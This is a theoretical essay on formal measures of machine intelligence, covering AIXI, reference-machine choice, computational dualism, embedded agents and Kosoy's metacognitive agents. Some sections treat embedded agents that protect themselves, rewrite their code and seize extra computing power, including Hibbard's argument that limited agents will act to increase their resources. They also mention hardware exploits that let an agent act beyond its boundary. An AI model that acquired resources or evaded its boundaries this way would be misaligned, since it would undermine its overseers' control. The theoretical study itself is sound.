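Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) presents separating data efficiency from computation time as one of the theory's key insights. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a system whose public key is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can easily decrypt the message. AIXI needs almost no experience to decrypt it, because the key determines the primes and a short program can find them by trying every divisor. That program would take far too long on a real computer, but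 AIXI is defined without regard to computation time.

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest description of an environment requires determining which shorter programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run for ever, and no general method can do this. An algorithm can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its choice of action will eventually settle on AIXI's, but Hutter points out that there is never a way to tell whether it has done so. Legg and Hutter add that even if the complexities were known, working out the expected rewards would be infeasible in practice.

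The score itself has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing $K$ with a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. This would lower the weight of environments that take long to compute, but the score would still not penalize the agent for its own computation.

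Hutter's AIXItl is a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. A program could win every comparison by exaggerating, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof, of limited length $l_P$, that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward. It works as follows:

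1. Before the first cycle, check every string of length $l_P$ to see whether it is such a proof, and keep the programs that pass.
2. In each cycle, run all these programs for up to $t$ steps. A program that has not finished by then gets an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action.
3. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any single program within the limits. AIXItl takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle, after a setup of about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. Suppose $l$ is 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed characters, and $t$ is one second's work. Running $2^{100}$ programs one after another would take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years for a single action. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the similar point that brute-force approximations in general need very rapidly growing computing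 power for linear gains in intelligence.

The limit $t$ applies only to the programs inside AIXItl. AIXItl acts as their machine and clock by running them, stopping them at the deadline and supplying a default action. This creates a second boundary inside the agent, where computation is limited. At the outer boundary, the environment still waits for all $2^l \cdot t$ steps. AIXItl could not run on a machine that can do only $t$ steps per cycle, so it is not bounded optimal for that machine. It comes closer to asymptotic bounded optimality with a speedup of $2^l$, which is constant for a given $l$ but enormous.

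The limits also exclude some good programs. Hutter notes that a program may find good actions quickly but take too long to justify them with a high estimate, or its estimates may be sound but have no short proof. AIXItl can also switch programs in every cycle, so each must be able to continue a strategy that another started. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game.

### Changing the reference machine

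A program written for one universal computer can run on another if it comes with an interpreter, so description lengths on two reference machines differ by at most the length of an interpreter. Legg and Hutter expected this difference to be small for reasonable machines but acknowledged that it could change the ranking of agents. In the toy example, suppose a second machine describes Alternate in 6 bits, Slide in 5 and Repeat in 2, each within 3 bits of its length on the first machine. The alternating policy's score falls from 0.073 to 0.018 and the resting policy's rises from 0.033 to 0.127, which puts the resting policy ahead.

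If the interpreters take at most $c$ bits in either direction, each policy's score changes by at most a factor of $2^c$. Two policies are therefore guaranteed to keep their order only if one scores more than $2^{2c}$ times the other. But some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. If the shortest description of one of these takes 20 bits, every policy scores between $2^{-20}$ and 1. No score is then more than $2^{20}$ times another, so with 10-bit interpreters, no pair of policies is guaranteed to keep its order.

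In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) investigated how much damage a bad reference machine can do. The damage is limited for a predictor that weights hypotheses by their description length, because it makes a limited number of errors on a computable sequence, and changing the machine changes this number by at most a constant. The predictor sees the next item whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior (its initial weights) can keep it away from the evidence that would correct it.

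Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and let $\xi$ be the usual weighted mixture of all environments. Then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$ but pays nothing for ever after the first departure. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so $\xi'$ is as legitimate as $\xi$ under the general definition.

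While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so nothing it observes can change their relative probabilities, $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$. With values scaled between 0 and 1, a departure from $\pi$ is worth at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$, even if $\xi$ would then give the maximum reward. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI with this prior does nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to be worth more than 0.01, even if another action would be worth 1.

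In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, the same method can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. This works only if AIXI takes rewards beyond the next one into account. Otherwise, the threat of later punishment has no effect and AIXI predicts well. More generally, a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes.

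Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's universal intelligence score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, even if the scoring weights stay the same. Changing the weights can also lower the score of an unchanged AIXI. For example, an environment could give no reward forever after the first action AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other. If that environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and the best policy scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also show that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible under some choice of weights.

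Comparing policies environment by environment, without weights, does not rank them. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in one. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. Either of two policies that ever earn different rewards can therefore score higher, depending on the weights.

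Leike and Hutter regard their bad machines as unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. Requiring short interpreters between the chosen machine and a standard one would not exclude every dogmatic prior. By their estimate, programs for the original machine need only about 7 extra bits on the dogmatic one if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter has to include a description of $\pi$, but that description is short if $\pi$ is a policy such as doing nothing. The requirement also depends on already having a standard machine. Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

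*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers should agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that stands out enough for everyone to choose it. The score would then be definite, but only by convention. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in the mathematics of description length, which is to prove only results that hold for every universal machine. This works well for prediction, but it would leave universal intelligence unable to rank policies.

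Some guarantees hold for any choice of reference machine. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, although it may learn nothing about better ones. An agent called BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the best still available to it. But it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard of average performance by falling into a trap where even the best policy earns little reward.

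### Computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, takes Leike and Hutter's result as a sign that the concept of intelligent software is flawed. Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that AI researchers have repeated Descartes' mistake in what he calls computational dualism, with software as the mind, hardware as the body and an interpreter as the gland.

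In his notation, $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the reality in which the agent succeeds or fails. Its performance is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so a claim about $f_1$ alone is subjective because it depends on $f_2$. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes the roles more precise:

$$f_1 \in \mathcal{C}, \qquad f_2: \mathcal{C} \to \Gamma, \qquad f_3: \Gamma \to \{0, 1\}$$

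Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of programs and $\Gamma$ the set of behaviours. The hardware $f_2$ turns a program into behaviour, and the environment $f_3$ determines whether that behaviour succeeds.

In the prime test, the program is $f_1$, the slow or fast machine is $f_2$, and $f_3$ returns 1 for a correct answer within a second, so changing only $f_2$ can change the result. Russell and Subramanian write the behaviour $f_2(f_1)$ as $\text{Agent}(l, M)$.

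Leike and Hutter's theorem is not evidence for this, because its reference machine encodes hypotheses about the environment and does not run the agent. It could not run AIXI anyway, because AIXI is incomputable.

| What changes | Agent's policy | Scoring weights | Part of Bennett's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference machine used for scoring | same | different | $f_3$ |
| The reference machine that defines AIXI's prior | different | same | $f_1$ |
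| The processor that runs the prime test | different | same | $f_2$ |

The first change affects only the test, the second affects what the agent assumes about the world, and neither affects the hardware. Bennett's 2023 paper blurs this by describing a case in which intelligence is relative to one universal machine while AIXI "runs on another". His 2025 paper defines $f_2$ as the hardware but still cites Leike and Hutter in support.

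In practice, the reference machine and the hardware can be the same. An approximation of AIXI might test hypotheses by running them directly on its own processor, and the processor's instruction set would then determine which hypotheses are short. But the agent's designer could add an emulator for another instruction set and so choose the reference machine separately from the hardware.

Leike and Hutter's general warning, that a claim about performance can depend on an unstated choice, carries over to Bennett. For software, the choice includes what the program means, since the same string of bits can do different things on different processors. Someone who holds that the agent is only the algorithm can reply that an algorithm includes the rules of its programming language. Every computer that follows those rules and has enough memory produces the same answers. In an environment that waits,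 $f_3(f_2(f_1))$ is then the same on all of them, so the choice of hardware makes no difference.

A defender of the algorithm-only view can also argue that a claim can depend on hardware without being subjective. Anyone can check how well a program performs on a stated machine, just as a chess engine's rating is definite once its opponents and time limit are fixed. Bennett adds that software is only a configuration of hardware, but two computers can share a configuration, and a claim about the program can be about what they share.

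These replies have two weaknesses. The algorithm-only view still includes an interpreter, though an abstract one, because the rules of a language amount to an idealised machine. The replies also don't cover tasks with deadlines, because the rules don't specify how long each step takes. Bennett's conclusion is therefore right for those tasks, but the prime test supports it better than the theorem he cites.

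### An agent as a constraint

Bennett's alternative replaces $f_3(f_2(f_1))$ with $f_2(f_3(f_1))$, where $f_2$ now stands for the laws of nature, $f_3$ for the environment that runs on them, and $f_1$ for a mind within that environment. In Orseau and Ring's embedded measure, the environment likewise computes the agent.

Bennett treats a fact as the set of possible environment states in which it holds. An abstraction layer is a chosen vocabulary of facts, such as all the facts about a particular computer. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold at once, and a completion adds further facts to it. In a task, the inputs are incomplete statements and the outputs are their completions, some of which are correct. A policy is also a statement, and it constrains which completions the agent may choose. Because the hardware provides the vocabulary and the policy is a constraint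 within it, the two cannot be separated as software and hardware can.

On this view, intelligence is the ability to generalise from few examples. Bennett recommends the weakest policy that fits the examples, the one with the most possible completions in the layer. He proves that if every task is equally probable, this policy is the most likely to generalise. He reported in 2023 that weak policies in his experiments generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

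Bennett contrasts weakness with simplicity, which he considers an artefact of the layer. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) shows that if the vocabulary contains every possible fact, a single fact can replace any statement. All policies can then be equally simple, however well or badly they generalise.

But weakness depends on the layer too. Imagine a world that contains one object, which is a red ball, a red cube, a blue ball or a blue cube. An agent has learned that "red and round" is correct and "blue cube" is not. The policies "red" and "round" both fit these examples. The vocabulary consists of "red", "round", "blue cube" and one more fact:

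| Fourth fact in the vocabulary | Completions of "red" | Completions of "round" | Weakest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red cube" | 3 | 2 | "red" |
| "blue ball" | 2 | 3 | "round" |

With "red cube" in the vocabulary, "red" has three completions ("red", "red and round", and "red and red cube") and "round" has two ("round" and "red and round"). With the other vocabulary, "red" has two and "round" has three. The recommended policy therefore changes even though the world and the examples stay the same, much as changing the reference machine reversed the order of the two toy policies.

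Including every possible fact in the vocabulary removes this bias, but it also removes the preference, because "red" and "round" each hold in two of the four states and so tie. The problem is worse in Bennett's 2023 version, which assumes infinitely many states. There, with every fact in the vocabulary, all policies made up of finitely many facts have the same infinite number of completions, so they all tie on weakness.

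Bennett partly accepts the dependence on the layer. His upper bound on intelligence applies to a policy and a vocabulary chosen together, and he says it is unattainable in practice because real systems have finite vocabularies. A better vocabulary therefore counts as greater intelligence, which puts the hardware inside the agent. But tasks are sets of statements, so treating all tasks as equally probable still depends on which statements are available. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) builds on this work and on his later Stack Theory, which both describe intelligence in terms of embodied abstraction layers.

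Bennett's 2025 paper also gives a comparison that needs no weights. System A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and some that B does not. On the four numbers in the prime test, the fast machine is more adaptable than the slow one. But this rule cannot rank many pairs of systems. Of the two invented chess engines, only engine A reaches a rating of 2700 with one second per move, and only engine B reaches 3100 with 100 seconds, so neither is more adaptable.

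## Environments that run the agent's code

Bennett wanted the environment to run the mind, and Orseau and Ring had already based a measure of intelligence on this arrangement in 2012. They objected that in earlier theories the agent runs on a separate computer, so nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite the agent, and the agent cannot improve the computer. They removed the separate computer in stages, starting from Russell's bounded optimality.

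### Moving the agent into its environment

Orseau and Ring read Russell as saying that the machine runs the program for a fixed time in each round and sends a default action if the program hasn't produced one. They express the machine's limits as two numbers, $\tilde t$ computation steps per round and $\tilde l$ bits of memory for code and working data together. They also let the program rewrite itself. In each round it outputs an action and the program that will run next, both within the limits. In this model, the agent can change its code but not $\tilde t$ or $\tilde l$.

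The next stage puts the agent's code and memory into the environment. The current program proposes a successor, and the environment returns the actual successor, which may be different. A separate computer with unlimited power still works out each proposal. But the environment's response can now depend on the code, so it can differ between two programs that always behave alike. For example, an environment could reward a program that tests primes by division and give no reward to one that looks up its answers, although both give the same verdicts. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and always gives every other agent a reward of 1. A policy by itself therefore no longer has a definite score.

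In the final stage, the environment also does the computing. Orseau and Ring write $\pi_t$ for the agent at time $t$ and call it a policy, although it is a program with its stored data. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible $\pi_t$ after the history so far, $\pi_{1:t-1}$. A utility function $u$ scores each history between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$, which add up to 1, determine how much each moment counts. The value of a history is

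$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

To calculate it, take each program that the environment might produce next, add its weighted utility to the value of everything that could follow, and average the results by probability. Actions and percepts do not appear separately because they are part of what the environment reads from and writes to the agent's memory. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value:

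$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(\pi_1)$$

Here $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to $\pi_1$, and later programs can be as long as the environment allows.

The definition no longer includes the time limit $\tilde t$. If the environment runs only part of a computation between two moments, $\pi_{t+1}$ contains the half-finished computation, and $\rho$ already accounts for this.

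### Ten steps per tick or a thousand

Suppose a world advances in ticks and runs a fixed number of steps of the agent's code in each. This number is 10 in the slow world and 1,000 in the fast world. At the start of the first tick, the world writes either 10,403, which is 101 × 103, or 10,007, which is prime, into the program's memory with equal probability. The utility is 1 whenever the memory contains the correct verdict on whether the number is prime and 0 otherwise, and the weights are $\gamma_t = 0.1 \times 0.9^{t-1}$.

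The prime test needs 100 divisions for 10,403 and 99 for 10,007. Let each division take one step and writing a verdict take none. In the fast world, the test finishes during the first tick, so $\pi_2$ and all later states contain the correct verdict, and the program's value is $\gamma_2 + \gamma_3 + \cdots = 0.9$. In the slow world, the same program needs ten ticks. The verdict first appears in $\pi_{11}$, and the value is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Two other programs are included for comparison:

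| Initial program | Value in the slow world | Value in the fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Write "composite" and stop | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Write "composite", then run the test | 0.62 | 0.90 |

If the third program fits within the length limit, no other program in the table does better in either world. If it is too long, the designer should install the guess in the slow world and the test in the fast one.

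Russell and Subramanian would treat the 10 and the 1,000 as properties of two machines, and get the same values. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the 10 and the 1,000 are facts about two worlds, like the numbers that the worlds display. The designer chooses only the initial code. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define this code, such as its programmers, make genuine choices, and that the programmers are themselves part of the environment.

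As in the earlier prime test, only the agent's speed relative to its environment matters. Hutter (2012) likewise observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that speeding up both equally has no net effect unless an external clock measures the time.

The calculation was possible only because the example specified $\rho$. Orseau and Ring admit that they know little about $\rho$ for the real universe, and Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that their framework includes no way to calculate it. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embedded agents but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The definition gives each initial program a definite score once $\rho$, $u$ and the weights are fixed, but it is little help to a designer trying to find a good program.

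### An agent inside a universal computer

Lewandowski and colleagues can prove more about the agent because they assume more about its environment. They want to formalise Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, which says that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Other researchers model this by capping the agent's memory, computation or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they limit the gains from making the agent larger.

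Their environments can simulate any algorithm and apply the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. They define an embedded agent as an automaton that the environment simulates:

$$\mathcal{A} = (\Omega|_X,\; \Omega|_Y,\; \Omega|_\Theta,\; u,\; \pi)$$

In the Game of Life, $X$, $Y$ and $\Theta$ are finite sets of cells for the agent's input, output and internal state, and $\Omega|_X$ is the set of patterns that the input cells can hold. The function $\pi$ maps the input and internal state to the output, and $u$, which is not a utility here, maps them to the next internal state. For a learning agent, the internal state could be the parameters of a neural network and $u$ its learning rule.

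Such an agent is always limited because it has finitely many internal states. Twenty cells of the Game of Life can hold $2^{20}$ patterns, or about a million. If the input never changes, the agent must return to an earlier pattern within that many updates and then repeat itself, so its output cannot have a longer period. A larger agent has a higher limit, but the environment is infinite and always exceeds it. The environment may also need several updates to carry out one update of the agent, so the agent generally cannot keep pace with the environment. The environment's dynamics determine the agent's speed, as in Orseau and Ring's framework.

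This proves that some behaviour is beyond every embedded agent, but not that the agent needs that behaviour. A small agent could play noughts and crosses perfectly in an infinite world. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose a goal for which more capacity is always useful. They call it interactivity. If $b$ records the agent's inputs and outputs, its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

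$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

The first term is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, and the second is the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future has a short description. An agent that chooses its actions by tossing coins also scores close to zero, because its past does not help to describe its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. The environment serves as the reference machine, so nobody has to choose one separately, but the lengths depend on the environment.

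Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable interactivity rises with the agent's capacity, and that an agent that stops learning falls short of that maximum. They regard interactivity as a measure of the ability to keep adapting, but call this a speculative thesis. A simple example casts doubt on it. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them in a loop. Describing the next 1,000 bits from scratch takes about 1,000 bits, but after one pass through the loop, a very short program can copy them from the past. The agent's interactivity is therefore about 1,000 bits, close to the maximum for its size, although it adapts to nothing. The proof counts any continuing change in an automaton's internal state as learning, including keeping track of a position in the loop.

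Shortest descriptions are generally uncomputable, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. A neural network receives only its own previous action as input and produces a new action made up of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor forecasts the network's future actions. Over ten simulated actions, the experimenters compare the squared errors of a frozen copy of the predictor with those of a copy that keeps learning, and they train the network to maximize the difference.

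Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, could not sustain their interactivity. Purely linear networks sustained it by producing actions that followed a slowly changing wave. Widening the linear networks helped slightly, and adding layers helped a lot. The networks had up to four layers, and training through ten actions gave them an effective depth of up to 40. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed.

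These results are weak evidence about embedding, because the experimenters set each network's size and nothing in the task could overwrite its code. They also complicate the idea of capacity, because the deeper networks were stacks of linear layers, which can compute only what a single linear layer can. According to Lewandowski and colleagues, the extra capacity let the deeper networks change their linear function more quickly.

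### Which later program is the agent

An embedded agent has a clear boundary when the designer installs it, but may soon lose that boundary. Orseau and Ring imagine a program written into a square of cells in the Game of Life. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart, so the program has to protect it, and both the program and the heart may drift away from the original cells. After the first few updates, $\pi_t$ may be only a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function depends on. Orseau and Ring leave open whether the initial program, the utility function or the weights define the agent's identity.

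The question would matter less if agents never changed their code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that it is possible to create an agent that could rewrite itself in any way but does not. Hibbard proves a similar result for an agent that is outside its environment, has all the computing power it needs and changes its code only for a strict improvement. This agent already makes the best choice at every step, so no replacement can do better by the agent's own standard. But an embedded agent has limited computing power and can often gain from a faster method. Its environment can also rewrite it, whether or not the change is an improvement.

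A rule that an agent must keep the same code would end its existence whenever it improved itself, and a rule that it must stay in the same cells would exclude an agent that moves to safety. A more promising rule is that each program must come from its predecessor's computation, so that an agent survives rewriting itself but not being rewritten by an outside attack. But the environment carries out both kinds of change. Lewandowski and colleagues' boundary offers a way to tell them apart, since a change belongs to the agent if the agent's internal state and input cells fully determine that change. However, their definition fixes the set of internal cells, so it does not cover an agent that expands into new ones.

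Orseau and Ring's value function avoids the problem by scoring only the initial program, which then gets credit for everything that happens later. Suppose the slow world replaces any program that has stopped with one that writes the correct verdict. A program that stops immediately has a successor with the right answer in $\pi_3$, so its value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. This is higher than any value in the slow column of the table, where no such replacement happens. The right number for a designer deciding what to install is 0.81, but it tells us almost nothing about the program's competence, because the program did nothing.

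### Computing power the agent acquires

An embedded agent can also raise its score by gaining more computing power. Suppose the slow world contains a switch that takes ten steps to flip, after which the world runs 1,000 steps of the agent's code per tick. A program that flips the switch and then runs the prime test has the correct verdict in $\pi_3$. It scores 0.81, while a program that only runs the test scores 0.35.

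Hibbard argues that agents which take their own limits into account will act to increase their resources. But such an agent cannot work out in advance what it would do with a faster computer, because the environment keeps running while the agent slowly simulates one. He proposes that the agent learn from its own history how changes in its resources affected its results. His example is chess, where programmers can use an approximate relation between search depth and rating to predict an improved program's strength before they build it. But flipping the switch would not help the program that always guesses "composite", because it has no use for the extra steps.

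Whether the gain counts as skill depends partly on what the comparison holds fixed. The prime test's score rises from 0.35 in the slow world to 0.90 in the fast one because of the change in circumstances, since the program is the same. The rise from 0.35 to 0.81 comes from the program, because both programs start in the same world with the same resources. But the program that stopped immediately also scored 0.81 in a world that happened to suit it, so success in one world is not enough to show skill.

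Scoring programs across a range of worlds measures skill better. Suppose there are two switches, only one works, and each is equally likely to be that one. A program that flips only the left switch before running the test scores 0.81 if that switch works and 0.31 if it doesn't, an average of 0.56. A program that flips both before testing scores 0.81 or 0.73, depending on which switch works, for an average of 0.77. The second program's lead counts as skill because it gets the extra computing power whichever switch works, whereas the first scores 0.81 only if the left switch works.

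Acquired resources can also turn a small early advantage into a permanent one. In Hibbard's experiments, two programs played matching pennies repeatedly, each using a lookup table to learn the other's behaviour. The tables started at equal length, then grew or shrank as the programs won or lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the table space and the other never recovered, unless the programs made random moves more often. The final table sizes are therefore poor evidence of which program was better at the start. Orseau and Ring's value function averages over accidents such as an early win, which an observer of a single run cannot do.

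The answer also depends on when scoring begins. If the initial program is scored, its success in finding and flipping the switch affects the score, so the extra computing power counts as part of its skill. If scoring begins with the program that exists after the first tick, the 1,000 steps are already available, and the score would be the same if somebody else had flipped the switch. The extra computing power is then part of that program's circumstances.

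## An agent that uses an outside computer

In the slow world, only programs that flipped the switch got extra computing power. In a 2019 discussion with Abram Demski, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a model in which a learning agent has an outside computer from the start and decides how to use it. Kosoy named the model Turing reinforcement learning. The computer is universal, meaning it can run any program. The agent runs a program by taking an action and receives the output as a percept.

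Each action therefore has two parts, $A = A_0 \times A_1$, and so does each percept, $O = O_0 \times O_1$. The parts marked 0 connect the agent to the world, and those marked 1 connect it to the computer. In the prime test, the agent receives 907 from the world through $O_0$ and requests a run of trial division through $A_1$. The computer returns "prime" through $O_1$, and the agent gives its answer through $A_0$.

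Giving the agent an outside computer is the most literal way to put computing power in the environment, and it avoids an earlier difficulty. If the machine that runs the agent belongs to the environment, it rewrites the agent's memory at every step without using percepts or actions. An outside computer only answers the agent's requests, and its answers reach the agent as percepts.

The agent treats the computer differently from the rest of its environment. It assumes from the start that the computer's answers are consistent, and it can connect them to the world through hypotheses such as "this device behaves as program $P$ would". The agent also decides which programs are worth running and when, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides in advance which hypotheses the agent can consider.

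In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renamed such agents metacognitive agents. The term "reinforcement learning" suggests that the agent can learn everything by trial and error, but some worlds contain traps, mistakes that no later action can undo. Running a program is usually harmless, so an agent that cannot safely experiment on the world can still experiment on the computer. Kosoy acknowledges exceptions, such as code that exploits a hardware flaw. Such a program makes the boundary leak again, because it affects the world by a route other than its output.

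### Learning that two programs agree

Kosoy illustrates the benefit with two hypotheses, both true. $H_1$ describes the world with a program $P_1$ that is short but slow. $H_2$ uses a program $P_2$ that is long but fast and always gives the same answers as $P_1$. The agent can learn $H_1$ from a few observations because it is simple, but $P_1$ takes too long for the agent to act on it. The agent could act on $H_2$ in time, but would need very many observations to learn it because it is complex. The agent therefore learns $H_1$ from the world and uses the computer in its idle time to learn $M$, the mathematical fact that $H_1$ and $H_2$ are equivalent.

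For example, suppose the world shows a random number from 2 to 1,000 for one second once a day. Pressing a button during that second earns a point if the number is prime and loses a point if it isn't. The world then reveals whether it was prime. The outside computer does ten steps per second. $P_1$ is trial division, which needs up to 30 steps, and $P_2$ looks the number up in a list of 999 yes-or-no entries, which takes one step.

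If $H_1$ is one of about 1,000 equally plausible short rules, and each day's result rules out half of those remaining, the agent needs about ten days to find it. Learning the list from the world takes far longer, because the agent sees only one entry a day and numbers repeat. After 999 days the agent would have seen about 63% of the numbers, and seeing all of them would take about 7,500 days on average. The computer can test all 999 numbers in under 50 minutes.

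| What the agent learns | Days of observation | Time on the computer | Answers within a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ alone | about 10 | none in advance | only if 10 divisions are enough |
| $H_2$ from the world | about 7,500 | none in advance | always |
| $H_1$ and $M$ | about 10 | under 50 minutes | always |

The third agent ends up with the same list as the second, but gets it almost entirely from the computer. In general, Kosoy wants the number of observations an agent needs to depend on the complexity of the hypothesis about the world, and the number of program runs to depend on the complexity of the mathematical fact. She presents this as a goal for the theory, not a theorem.

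The example is unusually easy in two respects. First, the agent can check every number. Most programs accept an unlimited number of inputs, so an agent could test only some of them and would have to generalise. Second, running $P_1$ produces the list that $P_2$ needs. If $P_2$ were instead an ingenious fast test for primes, the agent would have to find that test before it could check that the two programs agree.

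Kosoy also gives a mathematical reason to keep the agent separate from the computer. Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true hypothesis. If the modeller counts the computer as part of the agent, there are two natural ways to define regret. The first leaves out the computer's answers and compares the agent only with what it could guarantee without them, so the agent would not be penalized for never testing 907. The second compares the agent with one that knows every program's output in advance. This leads back to agents like AIXI, and feasible agents usually can't meet the standard. Kosoy instead compares the agent with one that knows the true hypothesis but still has to run programs to get their outputs.

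### How rare a policy is

Kosoy has also proposed a measure of intelligence, $g$. For a given goal, it expresses how rarely a randomly drawn policy does as well as policy $\pi$:

$$g(\pi \mid \zeta, U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\,\right]$$

Here $U$ is the utility function, $\zeta$ gives the probabilities of the possible environments, and $\xi$ is the distribution of rival policies. If half of the rivals do at least as well, $g$ is 1 bit, and if one in 1,024 does, 10 bits. Kosoy notes that this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, applied to policies.

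The original four numbers are 21, 97, 221 and 907, and a correct answer scores one point while a pass or a mistake scores none. A policy gives one of three answers to each number, so there are $3^4 = 81$ policies, which we assume are equally likely. The slow machine's policy scores two points, and 33 of the 81 policies score at least that many, so its policy has $g = \log_2(81/33) \approx 1.3$ bits. This low value seems fair, since always answering "composite" also scores two. The fast machine's policy is the only one that scores four, so it has $g = \log_2 81 \approx 6.3$ bits.

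For a fixed $U$ and $\zeta$, a policy with higher expected utility never has a lower $g$, whatever the distribution of rivals. The distribution affects only how far apart the values of $g$ are. Kosoy makes complex policies less likely, with probabilities proportional to $2^{-C(\pi')}$. The complexity $C$ is a weighted sum of the length of a program for the policy, the memory needed to produce and run the policy, and the logarithms of the times needed to produce and run it. $C$ can therefore include the time and memory used in training, which bounded optimality does not count.

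The logarithm puts searching and storing on the same scale. Searching through all strings of $n$ bits takes about $2^n$ steps, so if the logarithm has a weight of 1, the search adds about $n$ bits of complexity, as much as storing the answer would.

Suppose that only two programs answer all four numbers correctly. One tests for primes, is 10 bits long and takes 32 steps, so its complexity is $10 + 5p$ if only running time has a price, $p$. The other is a stored list, which is 14 bits long and takes one step, so its complexity is 14 at any price. If the probabilities are exactly $2^{-C}$, the value of $g$ for a perfect score depends on the price:

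| Price of running time, $p$ | Complexity of the test | Complexity of the list | $g$ for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 14.0 |

In Halpern and Pass's games, a larger penalty on computation lowers the score of an agent that computes, but here it raises the score, because it makes successful rivals rarer without applying to the agent itself. Kosoy claims that in general, increasing the penalty can lower $g$ by at most a constant. An agent that is very intelligent by this measure when the penalty is small is therefore still very intelligent when it is large.

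In a second version of $g$, the goal also has to be inferred. Any policy perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does, so Kosoy subtracts the complexity of the goal and of the assumed environment from the score. That contrived goal takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, which leaves a $g$ of about zero. She says this version changes by at most a constant between reference machines, a guarantee that universal intelligence lacks.

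### The envelope

Kosoy calls the outside computer the "envelope" and uses "core" for the part of the agent that chooses which programs to run. She suggests that the policy now reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts", since it includes requests to the envelope as well as actions in the world. To specify an agent, a modeller has to describe the envelope and supply the core's source code. Kosoy adds that $g$ may need a penalty for complicated descriptions of the envelope. Without one, a modeller could make a core look better than it is by describing a computer that returns whatever answers the core needs.

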